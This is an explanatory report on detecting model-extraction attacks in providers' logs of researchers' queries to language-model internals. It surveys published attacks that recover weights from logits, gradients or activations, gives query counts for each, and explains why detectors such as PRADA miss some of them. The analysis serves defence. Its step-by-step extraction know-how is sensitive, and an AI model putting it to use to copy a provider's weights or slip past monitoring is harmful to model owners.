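# Detecting model extraction in logs of researchers' queries to model internals

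## What is in a researcher's query log, and who would misuse the access?

Model extraction means using query access to an AI model to rebuild some or all of its weights, or to reproduce its behaviour. Weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has all of them can run the model without its owner. Companies with valuable language models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries and receive replies. The provider can keep a query log that records each query, who sent it, when, and the reply. Detecting extraction means searching this log for queries that are better explained by copying than by ordinary use.

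Most customers get only text back from a model. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities, or study how it reaches its answers, have reasons to want the numbers it computes along the way, and sometimes to change those numbers during a run. An interface that allows this is an internal-access endpoint. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists wider third-party access to models and the prevention of model theft as separate open problems, and warns that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure. Logging partly resolves this conflict, because the provider can grant access and monitor how people use it. It is hard to say how well the monitoring would work, because researchers have tested nearly all published detectors on image classifiers or text traffic, not on requests for internals.

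### What the endpoints return

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors it receives and outputs one vector per token. These output vectors are the activations. In the usual design, all these vectors have the same length, called the model's hidden width. After the last layer, a large matrix turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

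A gradient measures how much one chosen number, such as the logit of the word "yes", would change if an activation or weight in the model changed slightly. Researchers also make interventions, which are requests that replace or shift an activation during a run. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different prompt. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour.

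Auditors classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as embeddings, activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the weights. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, a very light grey-box form in which a researcher can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

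Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, keep the black-, grey- and white-box levels but define white-box access differently from Casper and colleagues. Their white-box level consists of full access to activations, gradients and logits, with the ability to change internal states and to fine-tune (train the model further) on a custom objective. It does not require possession of the weights. A researcher who can read and edit every activation through an API, without having the weights, therefore has white-box access by Charnock and colleagues' table but some form of grey-box access by Casper and colleagues' definitions. That researcher's log matters most for detecting extraction, and a provider cannot determine from the label alone what the endpoint reveals.

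Few outsiders have such access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators were often restricted to black-box queries. Closer arrangements have begun since then, including the on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

### What an extractor wants

Someone trying to copy a model may want its behaviour, its weights, or facts about its design. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes all three as part of one threat, but extracting each takes a very different amount of data.

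To copy a model's behaviour, an attacker sends it many prompts, saves the replies and trains a second model on the pairs, a technique called distillation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, distinguish a broad form, which uses diverse prompts to transfer general ability, from a targeted form, which aims to copy one skill. They also note continuing allegations that some AI developers have built competitive models this way. The survey also counts theft of training data and secret prompts as extraction, but neither yields a copy of the model. The copy's internals need not resemble the original's. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the target on some range of tasks, from fidelity, where it gives nearly the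 same output on every valid input.

Recovering weights, a high-fidelity goal, has been feasible for small networks for years. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who can compute the gradients of a two-layer ReLU network, in which each unit outputs either zero or its input, can rebuild it almost bit for bit. Later attacks did not need access to gradients because they estimated them by finite differences, changing the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in input. Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why such attacks fail on production language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount; they use other activation functions; they contain parts, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle; they are orders of magnitude larger; and they return outputs of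 limited precision.

An internal-access endpoint weakens some of these obstacles. An intervention accepts a vector of arbitrary numbers, so an attacker can again make tiny changes, and the endpoint may return activations at higher precision than an ordinary API offers. Size and architecture remain obstacles. Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though their formal threat model assumes an attacker who sees only outputs.

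An attacker can extract part of a model through the ordinary API. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, this way for under $20. If *g* is the last activation vector, of length *h*, and **W** is the final matrix, the logits are **W***g*. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and *h* is 4,096, each reply is a list of 32,000 numbers, but all such lists lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than *h* replies will therefore find that new ones are linear combinations of old ones. The number at which this happens is the hidden width, and the same replies give **W** up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that logits alone cannot determine.

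An endpoint that returned both the logits and the vector *g* would remove that last ambiguity. Each token position would supply one known input and one known output of the same matrix, so 4,096 independent positions would in principle determine **W** exactly, though rounding means that somewhat more would be needed in practice. With the sizes above, **W** has about 131 million entries, a little under 2% of a model with 7 billion parameters. A thief could not run the model with only those entries, but would have an exact copy of part of its secret weights.

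Architectural facts are the cheapest information to extract. Carlini and colleagues established hidden widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same bottleneck to estimate the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, with queries costing under $1,000. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. An activation endpoint defeats those changes, because the length of each vector it returns reveals the width.

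### One request, field by field

The invented record below describes a single request to a model of width 4,096. A researcher adds a steering vector at layer 10 and reads the activations at three later layers.

| Field | Invented entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Project 0417, key 2 | Which requests belong together, and which research plan to hold them against. Not who was at the keyboard. |
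| Time | 12 November 2026, 03:14 UTC | Pace, and breaks in routine. Weak alone, since honest scripts run at night too. |
| Prompt | 128 tokens, a request for travel advice | Whether the prompts follow a research question, range over every subject, or consist of random tokens. |
| Layers | 12, 16, 20 | Whether the user reads scattered layers or the input and output of the same one, which is what solving for its weights requires. |
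| Positions | All 128 | How many vectors the user gets for each prompt. |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | How exactly the user could solve for weights. |
| Bytes returned | 3,145,728 | The total volume taken out and, by division, the hidden width. |
| Vector supplied | 4,096 numbers, added at layer 10 | Whether the vector comes from another run, as in patching, or belongs to a series of tiny steps in one direction, as in finite differences. |

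Three layers times 128 positions makes 384 vectors. Each number takes 2 bytes, so the hidden width is 3,145,728 / (384 × 2) = 4,096. No detector could prevent this leak, because the first honest request reveals the width. A provider that wants to keep the width secret has to protect it through the design of the endpoint or a contract.

Bytes returned is also a better measure of exposure than the number of requests, which is what text services usually count. This request looks like one line in the log and carries 384 vectors. If the same user asked for the final activations and the full logits at all 128 positions, 32 requests would supply the 4,096 pairs that determine the final matrix, provided that the vectors were independent. Carlini and colleagues found something close to this in practice: with random prompts, the dimension they measured matched the true width to within one in five of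 six open models. (The exception was GPT-2 Small, which effectively uses 757 of its 768 dimensions.)

None of the entries in the table is suspicious by itself. A student studying how a model represents politeness might send exactly this request. The record also omits why the request was made and what happened to the data afterwards, which an investigator would very much want to know. Casper and colleagues observe that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from reconstructing a model. Sharing a small subset of weights is probably harmless, while sharing the products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction. A log therefore has to identify exactly which quantity the endpoint returned, and "activations" may be too vague a label.

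### Who would misuse the access

A dishonest researcher passes the provider's checks, holds a valid account and wants to extract the model. The identity information in the log is then accurate, and the account may have no honest period to compare against. Any evidence has to come from comparing the prompts, layers, positions, vectors and volume of the requests with the project the researcher described. No one knows how common such researchers are. Casper and colleagues argue that contracts, conflict-of-interest rules and legal liability could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to roughly that from a developer's own staff. They add that staff may be the greater danger, because developers regularly hire from one another. But that last comparison concerns know-how that people carry in their heads, so it offers little reassurance about a researcher who can run automated queries for a month.

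A thief may use a key stolen from an honest project, which is an ordinary risk in computer security. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems that included credential harvesting and the exploitation of LiteLLM, a gateway through which organisations route requests to AI models. Because the stolen account has a history, the provider can compare new requests with old ones and notice a change without knowing what extraction looks like. For example, a project might read layer 16 on weekday afternoons for three months and then request final-layer activations all weekend. The comparison is less useful if the thief first reads the project's old requests and imitates them.

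Some cases involve both insiders and outsiders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had reached Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. The group combined one member's valid access as a third-party contractor for Anthropic with a guess about where the model was located. This was unauthorised use, not extraction, but in a log organised by credential the traffic might well have looked like legitimate work.

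An intruder can also steal data that an honest project saved. Interpretability researchers often store activations to avoid requesting them twice, and 100,000 requests like the one in the table would fill about 315 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. If an intruder copies that disk a year later, the copying doesn't involve the provider's servers. The log from the year before contains only honest research, so even a very good detector would have found nothing. After the leak, the provider can still use the log to identify exactly which layers and prompts the stolen data covers.

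A breach at an AI industry partner has already had consequences of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, hackers took information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, and this later helped the Discord group guess where Mythos was. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators' fine-tuning datasets and notes on weaknesses in safety filters could also aid misuse if stored badly. Limiting what the endpoint returns and setting rules for storing and deleting data protect against this attacker better than any search of the log.

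### Windows, thresholds and error rates

A single request is weak evidence of extraction, so detectors usually classify requests in batches. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) defines the terms for text queries to language models. A window is a batch of queries that the detector classifies as a whole. It can come from one account, a group of accounts, or everything that reaches the service in a short interval. The paper's main experiments use windows of 1,500 queries. Reference traffic is a stock of past queries that the provider assumes to be honest.

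To set a threshold, the provider repeatedly draws two batches from the reference traffic and measures the distance between them, which shows how much honest use varies by chance. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances. A new window that is further than this from the reference traffic raises an alarm. The procedure needs no recorded attacks, which a provider is unlikely to have for internal-access endpoints. It does need honest reference traffic, and a project that was extracting from the start would contaminate it.

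A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest windows it flags, and its detection rate is the share of extraction windows it flags. Suppose a provider tests a detector on 200 honest windows that were not used to set the threshold, and on 20 windows in which its own staff try to extract the model. The detector flags 10 of the honest windows and 16 of the extraction windows, so its false positive rate is 5% and its detection rate is 80%. At these rates, if it ran on 1,000 windows of real research traffic, one of which contained an extraction, it would raise about 50 false alarms and have an 80% chance of catching the extraction. When extraction is rare, even a low false positive rate can leave investigators with far more false alarms than real ones.

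Extraction queries may also fill only part of a window. Liu and colleagues model this as a mixture, (1 − ρ)*P*<sub>b</sub> + ρ*P*<sub>a</sub>, where *P*<sub>b</sub> is the distribution of benign queries, *P*<sub>a</sub> that of the attacker's, and ρ the attacker's share. The smallest share they tested was 5%, or 75 queries in 1,500. The 32 requests that could determine a final matrix would make up about 2% of such a window, so a detector that looked only at the wording of the prompts would have to notice a smaller share than any they tested. The extraction would be much easier to see in the fields for layers and bytes returned.

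## What traces does each kind of extraction leave in the log?

Extraction methods differ in how much querying they require. One distillation campaign used 151 million exchanges, while a few pages of ordinary text may be enough to solve for a matrix if the endpoint returns the right activations. Some methods work with any text, but others need input vectors that no ordinary prompt would produce.

### Distillation

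Distillation takes many queries because the copy learns from examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese AI laboratories: more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The prompts concentrated on skills worth training into another model, chiefly coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which produces training data for reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

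Single prompts looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might do. The sign of distillation was tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of under 700 each, so many of those accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers. A later campaign averaged far more, roughly 43,000 exchanges per account. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, from more than 3,500 accounts, to operators linked to Alibaba.

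NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and enterprise-scale throughput. The advisory also describes companies spreading their requests over several providers and resellers, which leaves only part of the campaign in any one provider's log.

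All of this traffic returned only text. Few researchers have access to internals, and a project that sent millions of coding prompts would have trouble explaining them. But Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Experiments with gradients suggest that distillation may also need far fewer prompts when each reply includes internals.

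### Logits

If an endpoint returns complete logits, the method of Carlini and colleagues needs only slightly more prompts than the model's hidden width *h*, because every logit vector is the final matrix **W** times an activation vector of length *h*. When the attacker collects these vectors as the columns of a matrix **Q**, the rank of **Q** (its number of linearly independent columns) stops growing at *h*, provided the activations span all *h* dimensions.

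In practice, rounding makes every column look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of **Q**, which measure how strongly the columns vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and looked for the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, they could not find the width with fewer than 2,048 replies. With slightly more, the number of large singular values stopped growing and the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation recovered the final matrix, up to the unknown *h* × *h* factor, with an error at least 100 times smaller than that of a random guess. It worked at 16-bit precision on models as large as LLaMA 65B, so ordinary rounding protects little against this attack.

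Their prompts were random, but the argument requires only that the activations point in enough different directions, and ordinary text probably does that too. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) used logits from ordinary text for the harder task of removing part of the remaining ambiguity in **W**. The last normalisation step puts activation vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, which they fitted for a model of width 64. At width 4,096 the ellipsoid has about 8.4 million coefficients, so an attacker would need about that many logit vectors, and the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson et al. consider the method infeasible for production models.

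The basic attack left a far larger trace on commercial APIs before OpenAI and Google changed them. OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, and read their logits relative to the fifth. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that takes 8,000 queries for one prompt and about 33 million for 4,096 prompts. The paper gives figures of the same order, with under 20 million queries for the final matrix of ada and under 40 million for babbage's. A log of the attack would contain each prompt thousands of times, with the bias moving steadily through the vocabulary. A variant needs fewer requests because the attacker forces the model to output the same token repeatedly, so that one request exposes several logit vectors. The log then contains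 many replies made of one repeated token.

The paper's proposed defences include banning requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, because the attack is ten times cheaper with both. The paper also proposes limiting biased queries per prompt, which the provider would have to enforce across all accounts together. Neither defence helps when an endpoint returns every logit in one reply, because the attack then needs about 4,100 logit vectors instead of 33 million queries. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer.

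### Gradients

A gradient contains more information than an output. For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, the gradient with respect to the input is *w* itself, so a single request copies the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. The gradient stays constant until the input crosses a point where a unit switches, and then it changes by plus or minus that unit's weight vector.

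The algorithm draws a random straight line through the space of inputs and finds the switching points along it by binary search. For *k* hidden units, the number of requests grows as *k* log *k*. With 1,000 units, the paper's bound comes to more than 50 search steps per unit, or more than 50,000 inputs on one line. Activations from real prompts do not line up like this. A provider that logs the vectors users supply could find the pattern with the same rank calculation that Carlini and colleagues used on logits, because points on one line span at most two dimensions. The last step determines the signs using a cluster of points around one centre and the negative of each point.

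Milli and colleagues also tried a cruder method that leaves no such pattern. They used ordinary images as queries and trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of an image classifier. For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Random noise also worked as queries on the digits, though less well. With noise, 10 gradient queries gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 output queries gave 71%.

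An attacker who gets gradients may therefore need neither strange inputs nor many queries, at least for small image classifiers. Gradients cut the number of queries about a thousandfold for a one-layer network but only about tenfold for ResNet-18, which, with VGG11, was the largest type tested. This trend suggests a modest reduction for language models, but that is a long extrapolation from such small networks. Even a tenfold reduction would cut a distillation campaign from 150,000 exchanges to 15,000, which a busy research project might send.

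### Chosen vectors

The feed-forward blocks of language models, which process each token's vector separately between attention steps, mostly use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. These have no switching points to search for. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses the curvature of the block's output instead. At any point, this curvature is a weighted mixture of contributions from the hidden units, and each contribution depends on the direction of one unit's weights. Different outputs mix the same contributions in different proportions, so an attacker who measures several mixtures can separate the contributions and recover the directions.

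Measuring the curvature takes a regular grid of probes: a centre, a small step each way along every axis, and small steps each way along every pair of axes. An input of *d* numbers needs 2*d*² + 1 probes. Hasan and Vassilev attacked small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, using 8,193 probes for a block of input width 64. The recovered directions had an average alignment with the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect. They then fitted the block's remaining weights from further queries and put the copy into the original model, whose top answer stayed the same over 92% of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack, but adjusting the step size brought average alignment back above 0.9.

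At width 4,096 the grid has about 33.6 million probes. The attack needs an endpoint that accepts a vector at the feed-forward block's input and returns the block's output. The block treats each position separately, so if the endpoint accepts a replacement vector at every position, one request could carry 1,024 probes and the whole grid would fit into about 33,000 requests. The log would then contain millions of vectors that differ from a common centre in only one or two coordinates, which would look bizarre.

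The theory for attention layers is more recent. An attention layer takes a weighted average over the tokens in a sequence, weighting each token by how well its vector matches the last token's. In January 2026, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues gave what they believe is the first proof that an attacker can recover such a layer by querying it, in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*. The layer they study has a single attention head (one set of weights for the average), takes a sequence of vectors chosen by the attacker and returns one number.

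The attack starts with sequences of one vector, which leave nothing to average, so *d* queries reveal the weights that turn a vector into an output. The attacker then sends sequences of two vectors. Each output is a mixture of two known numbers, so the attacker can work out the proportions. The proportion is a sigmoid function of a quantity that is linear in the unknown *d* × *d* attention matrix, so inverting the sigmoid gives one linear equation. About *d*² such queries determine the matrix, or 16.8 million at width 4,096. If the head works in a smaller space of *r* dimensions, as heads usually do, a multiple of *rd* is enough, where *rd* is about 524,000 for *r* = 128. The method still works with small errors in the outputs, under some conditions on the weights. It also extends to a one-layer transformer, given a separate method for learning the feed-forward part. The attacker cancels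 the effect of that part by sending every sequence twice, once with all its signs reversed.

Real models have many heads, and a query returns the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the weights of several heads are not always recoverable, since two heads with the same attention matrix are indistinguishable from one. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, August 2026) merges such heads and recovers the rest. For a model with *H* heads, each query sequence is one slightly altered vector followed by *m* copies of the original, with *m* running from 1 to 2*H*. As *m* grows, the altered vector's share of the average falls at a different rate in each head. The response follows the curve Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub>/(*m* + *r*<sub>*i*</sub>), and 2*H* points on it are enough to separate the heads.

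The total is 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads at width 4,096. None depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can prepare them all in advance and could split them among many accounts. The exact result assumes unrounded outputs, and Kim and Kim found that no single bound on the error holds for all models when outputs are approximate. Both papers cover only one layer, so they don't show how to copy a deep model.

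An endpoint that returns attention weights, which interpretability researchers often study, would remove much of this labour. Bhattamishra and colleagues had to infer each weight from the output. If the user can see the weights and the vectors that entered the layer, the logarithm of the ratio of two weights gives a linear equation directly, and ordinary text will do. (This holds for models that do not mix token positions into the match scores. Many current models do, which complicates the algebra.)

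### Four prompts of ordinary text

The counting argument for the final matrix applies to any linear map if an endpoint returns the vectors on both sides of it. If the map has 4,096 inputs, each output has 4,096 unknown weights, so 4,096 independent input-output pairs determine the whole matrix, however many outputs it has. A 1,024-token prompt supplies 1,024 pairs if the endpoint returns activations at every position, so in principle four prompts, or about 3,000 words of any text, are enough. If the matrix also has 4,096 outputs, the activations take up about 67 megabytes at 16-bit precision. The same four prompts would also be enough for four more matrices of this size if the request covered their inputs and outputs.

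Four prompts are slightly too few even in theory. In a model that reads from left to right, the first activation depends only on the first token, so four prompts with the same opening marker all give the same first vector. A fifth prompt makes up the shortfall. The inner layer of a feed-forward block is often four times as wide as the model, in which case its output matrix would need 16,384 pairs, or at least 16 prompts.

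The attacker also needs the right activations. Researchers commonly read the output of a whole layer, but attention, normalisation and an activation function separate one layer's output from the next. Because these steps are nonlinear, an attacker can't recover the weights from two successive layer outputs by simple algebra, though they could train a copy of the layer on them. Some combinations do expose a matrix, because they are its input and output. The final activations and logits expose the final matrix, and the activations of a feed-forward block's hidden units and the block's output expose its second matrix. A study of individual units might well request both the hidden units' activations and the block's output.

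Activations are also far from independent in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They attacked a privacy scheme in which the user's computer carries out the nonlinear steps and so receives the vectors entering and leaving each linear layer, in shuffled order. To undo the shuffling they needed nearly identical vectors, so they sent the same prompt repeatedly and got vectors that differed only by tiny random rounding errors. Because nearly identical vectors are poorly suited to solving equations, they used 16 times the theoretical minimum number of queries. For Pythia-70m, whose widest layer has 2,048 inputs, that meant 32,768 queries at an estimated cost of under a dollar, and that many repeats of one prompt would be easy to notice in a log.

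The stolen weights were close to the originals but not exact. On a standard text sample, the copy of Pythia-70m had a perplexity of 44.5 against the original's 31.8 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). After at most six minutes of further training, it reached 32.4. The copy of GPT-2 went from 47.9 to 21.15, almost the original's 21.11. Li and colleagues report that accuracy tends to fall as models grow, but varied prompts and unshuffled activations should make the equations easier to solve. If the factor of 16 carried over to the 4,096-input example, the attacker would need 64 prompts instead of four, which an honest student could still send in a morning.

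Finite precision adds to the problem. The activations hardly vary along some directions, and solving for the weights divides by that small variation, which magnifies any rounding error. Li and colleagues discarded directions in which the variation was less than a ten-millionth of the largest. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant digits, so an attacker limited to that precision would have to discard many more directions or collect enough extra pairs to average out the errors. Limited precision is a bigger obstacle to recovering the exact weights than to making a working copy, because activations on ordinary text vary little along these directions.

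### Strange inputs, high volume, or neither

The table compares the methods at a width of 4,096 unless it gives another setting. The volumes for language-model internals are calculated from published formulas because the experiments used much smaller models.

| Method | What the endpoint must return | Strange inputs? | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Text | No, but repetitive in bulk | 150,000 to 151 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic described |
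| Final matrix, commercial API | Log-probabilities under a chosen bias | Ordinary prompts, but systematic bias settings | About 33 million queries |
| Final matrix, complete logits | All logits | No | About 4,100 logit vectors |
| Gradient search, ReLU network | Gradients at chosen inputs | Yes, points on a line | More than 50,000 requests for 1,000 hidden units |
| Training on gradients | Gradients | No | 10 to 100 queries for small image classifiers; unknown for language models |
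| Feed-forward curvature | Block output for chosen vectors | Yes, a regular grid | About 33.6 million vectors |
| Attention with 32 heads | Layer output for chosen vectors | Yes, repeated vectors | About 2.1 billion sequences |
| Solving a linear map | Activations on both sides | No | 4,096 vectors at minimum, perhaps 65,000 |

Detectors that compare the distribution of inputs with ordinary use can pick up the grid, line and repeated-vector attacks. Volume limits work against distillation and the piecemeal logit attack. Neither helps much when a user solves for a linear map or collects complete logits, and the same may be true of training on gradients. An attacker using these methods can send ordinary prompts in ordinary amounts, so the provider would have to look at which quantities the user requested together and how many independent vectors the account had already collected from each side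 of the same matrix.

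## How do detectors judge a sequence of queries?

Researchers built most extraction detectors for image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label, sometimes with a probability for every possible label. Users receive no activations and cannot send vectors into the middle of the model, so the logs hold little more than accounts, times, pictures and labels. Attackers usually extract a classifier by distillation, which a detector has to recognise from their choice of pictures.

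Attackers choose which pictures to send in several ways. An attacker with a small set of real examples, say a hundred, can turn them into thousands by shifting every pixel slightly to probe where the model changes its answer. An attacker with no examples can train a generator to make synthetic pictures from noise. Attackers can also send ordinary photographs from large public collections such as ImageNet, as the Knockoff Nets attack does.

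### PRADA and the spacing of queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) described what they believed was the first generic detector of model extraction. The detector relies on the fact that distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The paper assumes that the distances between an honest client's pictures roughly follow this pattern. An attacker who alters pictures by a fixed step produces the same distance repeatedly, which puts a spike in the curve.

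1. The model classifies the new picture.
2. PRADA measures the distance from this picture to every stored picture from the same client with the same predicted class, and keeps the smallest. The first picture of a class has nothing to compare with, so PRADA only stores it.
3. PRADA adds the smallest distance to one list that covers all classes. It also stores the picture, unless the picture is very close to one it already holds.
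4. When the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and computes a statistic called the Shapiro-Wilk *W* from the rest.
5. If *W* is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

To compute *W*, PRADA sorts the distances from smallest to largest, *x*<sub>(1)</sub> to *x*<sub>(*n*)</sub>, and takes

*W* = (Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>(*i*)</sub>)² / Σ (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x̄*)²

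where *x̄* is the mean and the constants *a*<sub>*i*</sub> reflect how a sorted sample from a normal distribution would be spaced. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and falls as they depart from it.

In the invented example below, each picture has four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model sorts pictures into two classes, A and B. The attacker starts with six real pictures.

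| Query | Pixels | Predicted class | Nearest earlier picture of that class | Distance added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | A | None | None |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | B | None | None |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | A | Query 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.10 | A | Query 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.55 | A | Query 1 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.75 | A | Query 4 | 0.65 |
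| 7 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | A | Query 1 | 0.20 |

Query 7 is query 1 with every pixel raised by 0.1, so its distance from query 1 is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. The attacker then alters the other five pictures by the same amount, so each is also 0.2 from its original. If the predicted classes do not change, the list after 12 queries holds 0.50, 0.60, 0.45, 0.65 and six values of 0.20, and *W* is 0.74.

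Now suppose an honest client sends 12 real pictures and the ten distances are 0.50, 0.60, 0.31, 0.72, 0.42, 0.53, 0.38, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.56, which gives a *W* of 0.99. The real detector would wait for more distances, but with a threshold of 0.95 only the attacker's list would set off an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for German traffic signs (GTSRB). On the digits, with δ at 0.95 or 0.96, it detected all three attacks they tried and raised no false alarms. Two attacks began with 100 real pictures, and PRADA detected them after 120 to 140 queries, soon after the attacker switched to altered pictures. The third began with 5,000 random images, and PRADA detected it only at query 5,560. PRADA responds to a change in how the attacker makes pictures, so it could miss an attacker who uses only existing ones.

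On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 produced no false alarms, but PRADA missed one of four attacks because that attack's larger steps happened to produce distances like those between real signs. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught the attack after 440 queries, with a reported false positive rate of only 0.1%. That rate leaves out one kind of legitimate use that Juuti and colleagues had simulated, in which a car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches. The pictures in each series are very close to each other and far from those in the next, and at the higher threshold they set off many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA perhaps cannot be reliably deployed everywhere.

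Tests by other groups confirmed that PRADA is weak at detecting attacks that use ordinary photographs. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) ran PRADA on windows of 500 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It flagged 97% and 94% of the windows from two attacks that alter pictures, but only 4% and 2% from two versions of Knockoff Nets, which uses ordinary photographs.

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) also looks for queries that resemble one another, but it measures distances between the outputs of a trained network, the similarity encoder, instead of distances between pixels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had built an earlier history-based detector for a related attack, in which someone searches for small changes to a picture that fool the classifier. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues call SEAT ineffective against natural photographs that do not resemble each other, but that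 may be too strong. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINet*, compared several detectors and found that SEAT flagged 45% to 65% of 500-query windows of natural photographs on three of four classifiers, and none on the fourth, which classified faces. SEAT flagged 69% to 91% of such windows when the pictures were altered.

### Why ordinary photographs are hard to catch

Real photographs show no signs of being synthetic, so when an attacker sends them, the provider has to judge whether an honest customer would send the same ones. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, gave an early warning that this can be hard. They sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each of five classifiers and trained copies that kept between 75% and 97% of the originals' accuracy. They then built a detector that judges one picture at a time. It is a network already trained on ImageNet,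 with a new last layer trained to separate the victim model's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet ones.

On four of the classifiers, which covered bird species, retina scans, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 93% of attack pictures and passed at least 93% of honest ones. On Caltech256, which has 256 categories of varied objects, it caught 63% of attack pictures and passed only 56% of honest ones. Random guessing would score 50% on both. Atli and colleagues also tried three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs. With thresholds that passed the same 56% of honest pictures, two of them did better than the new detector, catching 87% and 88% of attack pictures. But few services could accept turning away 44% of honest pictures, and with thresholds that passed 95% of them, the three methods caught only 5% to 13% of attack pictures.

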